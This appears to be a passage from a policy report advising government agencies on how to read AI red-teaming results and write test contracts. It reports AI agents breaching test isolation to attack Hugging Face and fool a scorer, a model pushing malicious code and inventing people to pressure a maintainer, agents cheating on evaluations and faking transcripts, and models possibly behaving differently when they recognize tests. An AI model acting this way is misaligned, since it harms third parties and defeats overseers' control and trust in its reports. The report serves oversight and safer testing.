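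CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published in 2026, analyzes a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, but this is less alarming than it sounds because even a model that rarely fails would probably do so at least once in that many attempts. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that failed on average once in 5,000 attempts would have had a 98 percent chance of failing at least once.

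Some models failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. An agency therefore can't assume that paying for a more capable model will get it better security.

### Updates, settings and retraining

Even a thorough test describes one version of a product on one date. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version was the first model to complete a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but a buyer relying on a report from launch day would have underestimated what the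 model could do.

Filters can change faster than models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic announced it would alter certain requests about developing frontier models without telling the user, then reversed this within 48 hours after an outcry. Now, when a filter detects a request about frontier model development, biology or cyberattacks, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user can see the switch. A red team that sends Fable 5 a thousand requests for attack code may therefore be testing the filter and Opus 4.8. A change notice could disclose this arrangement to the buyer, but the test report still has to state which model answered.

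A model's instructions and surrounding software matter as much as its version. After one of its tests went badly wrong in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks computers outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its baseline when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its research systems. But if the finding is right, buyers face a risk that an integrator that rents the same model and writes its own instructions will leave out much of what made Codex safer.

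Extra tools can add risks. In the 2025 hijacking tests, CAISI gave the agent access to a command line, and its testers were frequently able to make the agent run a program from an untrusted source. An assistant that can only write text can't run programs, so a test report on it would not cover this risk if the agency connected it to a command line six months later.

Test results can also depend on how much computation a model uses to reason. OpenAI let some of its test agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and found that their misbehavior varied with the amount of reasoning. A buyer who raises the reasoning limit to get better answers may be using the model under conditions that differ from those of the test.

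There is less evidence on retraining. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight models that biologists use to study and design proteins. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on new examples). Chat assistants are a different kind of model, so the result only suggests that the same may be true of them. In distinguishing one of its internal models from a related one, OpenAI noted that later training shapes much of a model's behavior. By the same reasoning, a buyer can ask for new tests of an assistant that an integrator has retrained on government documents.

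### Models that recognize a test

A buyer can close the other gaps by testing the exact product it will use, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. In January 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) expanded its guidance on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test of dangerous capabilities.

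In 2026 AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither model tried to do so on its own initiative. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because if a model recognizes all 30,000 tests, the 0.01 percent limit on its failure rate applies to its behavior in tests and may be useless for predicting its behavior elsewhere.

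A model that believes nothing around it is real may also behave worse than usual. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed a cybersecurity test in a simulation and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

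Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence, and not to excuse it because the model thought it was in a simulation. A supplier might want to make that excuse, but the advice seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its targets are imaginary during a test could make the same mistake in real use. Good behavior deserves less weight if the model recognized that it was being tested.

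Capability scores have a related weakness. In one analysis of cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes attempted to cheat, so a high score might reflect a shortcut through the test software rather than skill at finding security flaws. The buyer needs to know whether anyone checked the test records for cheating.

### Two tests that reached real targets

To test a model's cyber capabilities, testers usually switch off its filters, give it tools and tell it to break into a computer system. In July 2026, testers lost control of two such tests.

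OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared software service. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

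According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company and a third party's application as staging points. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Later that month, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual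 traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong. This should not be read as a 21 percent failure rate, because the runs were not independent: one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The settings were also unlike those of any product on sale.

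Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a common failure in these and other incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Neither organization used purpose-built tools to monitor its agents live. But OpenAI staff also received warnings that they didn't act on. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

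### Terms for a test that could cause harm

The Record noted that the incidents raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. A purchase contract that lets a government test an AI agent should settle these questions before testing begins. An agency that gives an agent a command line and tells it to break into a network needs all of the guidance below, while a city that sends attack prompts to an assistant with no tools or internet connection needs little of it.

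AISI now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The contract could require the tester to prove, before the first run, that the agent can't reach the internet, including through shared services like those OpenAI's agents exploited. A written assurance isn't enough, because Anthropic reports four other incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude it had no internet access when a configuration error had connected it.

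Someone also has to be able to stop the test. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agency could adopt almost the same wording. The tester should also check that every task has a legitimate solution, since impossible or wrongly described tasks contributed to both incidents.

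The contract should list the systems, accounts, methods and dates that the test covers. An integrator can authorize attacks on its own software, but not on the cloud company's or the developer's servers. Nobody in the supply chain can authorize attacks on the systems of third parties, such as Hugging Face or the maintainer of an open-source project. The developer should agree in writing not to close the tester's account for attacks within the agreed limits.

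Testers should also state the limits in the agent's prompt, including instructions to stay off real targets and to avoid manipulating people. AISI had left these instructions out because they had not seemed necessary. They can't replace isolation, though, because the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model may attack people even when it can say that the attack would harm them.

The FAR's general clause covers defects in what the supplier delivers but doesn't assign liability for damage that a test does to an outsider. A sensible division would make the tester pay if it left a connection open, and the supplier pay if it misdescribed the test environment or hid a known danger. Such a term would decide only who reimburses whom, and couldn't take away the outsider's right to sue either party.

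The contract should also say who warns the victims and how fast. Hugging Face announced a break-in four days before OpenAI told it where the attack came from. The tester should store its logs where the agents can't change them. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes were small, but in a dispute over who caused the damage, even a small one would give a lawyer grounds to challenge the logs.

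### What the results do establish

A single successful attack that others can repeat proves that the flaw exists in the configuration tested. The proof doesn't depend on random sampling, and the supplier can't rebut it by pointing to 299 failed attacks. Likewise, three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower prove that the model can complete it, though ten failures would not have proved that it can't.

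Repeating old attacks after a repair shows whether the repair stops them, but not whether it stops new ones. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, yet the strongest attack the red team designed for it usually succeeded. A buyer who pays for a second test should ask for some new attacks as well as old ones.

Red-teaming can also show that one product resists attack better than another, if the testers put equal effort into both. The testers don't need to know how often real attackers will try, which makes this comparison the most useful result for an agency choosing between bids. Equal effort means the same people, hours and number of attempts, with time to adapt the attacks to each product. CAISI's analysis of the 2026 data found that attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around.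 A team that develops all its attacks on the weaker product and then replays them on the stronger one will therefore probably exaggerate the difference.

Suppliers publish comparisons too, but often between their own models. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 places it between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but an agency choosing between Anthropic and Google needs a test that covers both companies' models. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, for example, also cover their American rivals.

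### What a useful report states

METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of candor about a test's limits, which the word "independent" alone would not convey. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could remove confidential information from the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the records. They also acknowledged that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope.

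A buyer should ask for the same openness about a product. The report should give:

- the exact version, the test dates, and which model answered if filters redirected some requests;
- the settings, including filters, standing instructions, tools, internet access and the limit on reasoning;
- who did the testing, who paid, who chose the scope, and what the supplier could edit or remove;
- the effort, in people, hours and attempts, and whether the testers designed attacks for this product;
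- attempts and successes for each kind of harm, after one try and after repeated tries;
- an upper limit for every result of zero;
- how the testers decided that an answer was harmful, and how they checked for cheating and broken tasks;
- any sign that the model recognized the test;
- each repair, with the results of old and new attacks afterward;
- anything that went wrong during the test, and the risks that nobody tested.

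Some details in a red-teaming report would help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer can leave the details of security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable parties can see them. A contract can likewise let the contracting officer see the counts and settings but let only a named laboratory see the working attacks. The laboratory could then rerun a sample of the attacks on the live product and tell the agency whether the report still describes what its staff are using.
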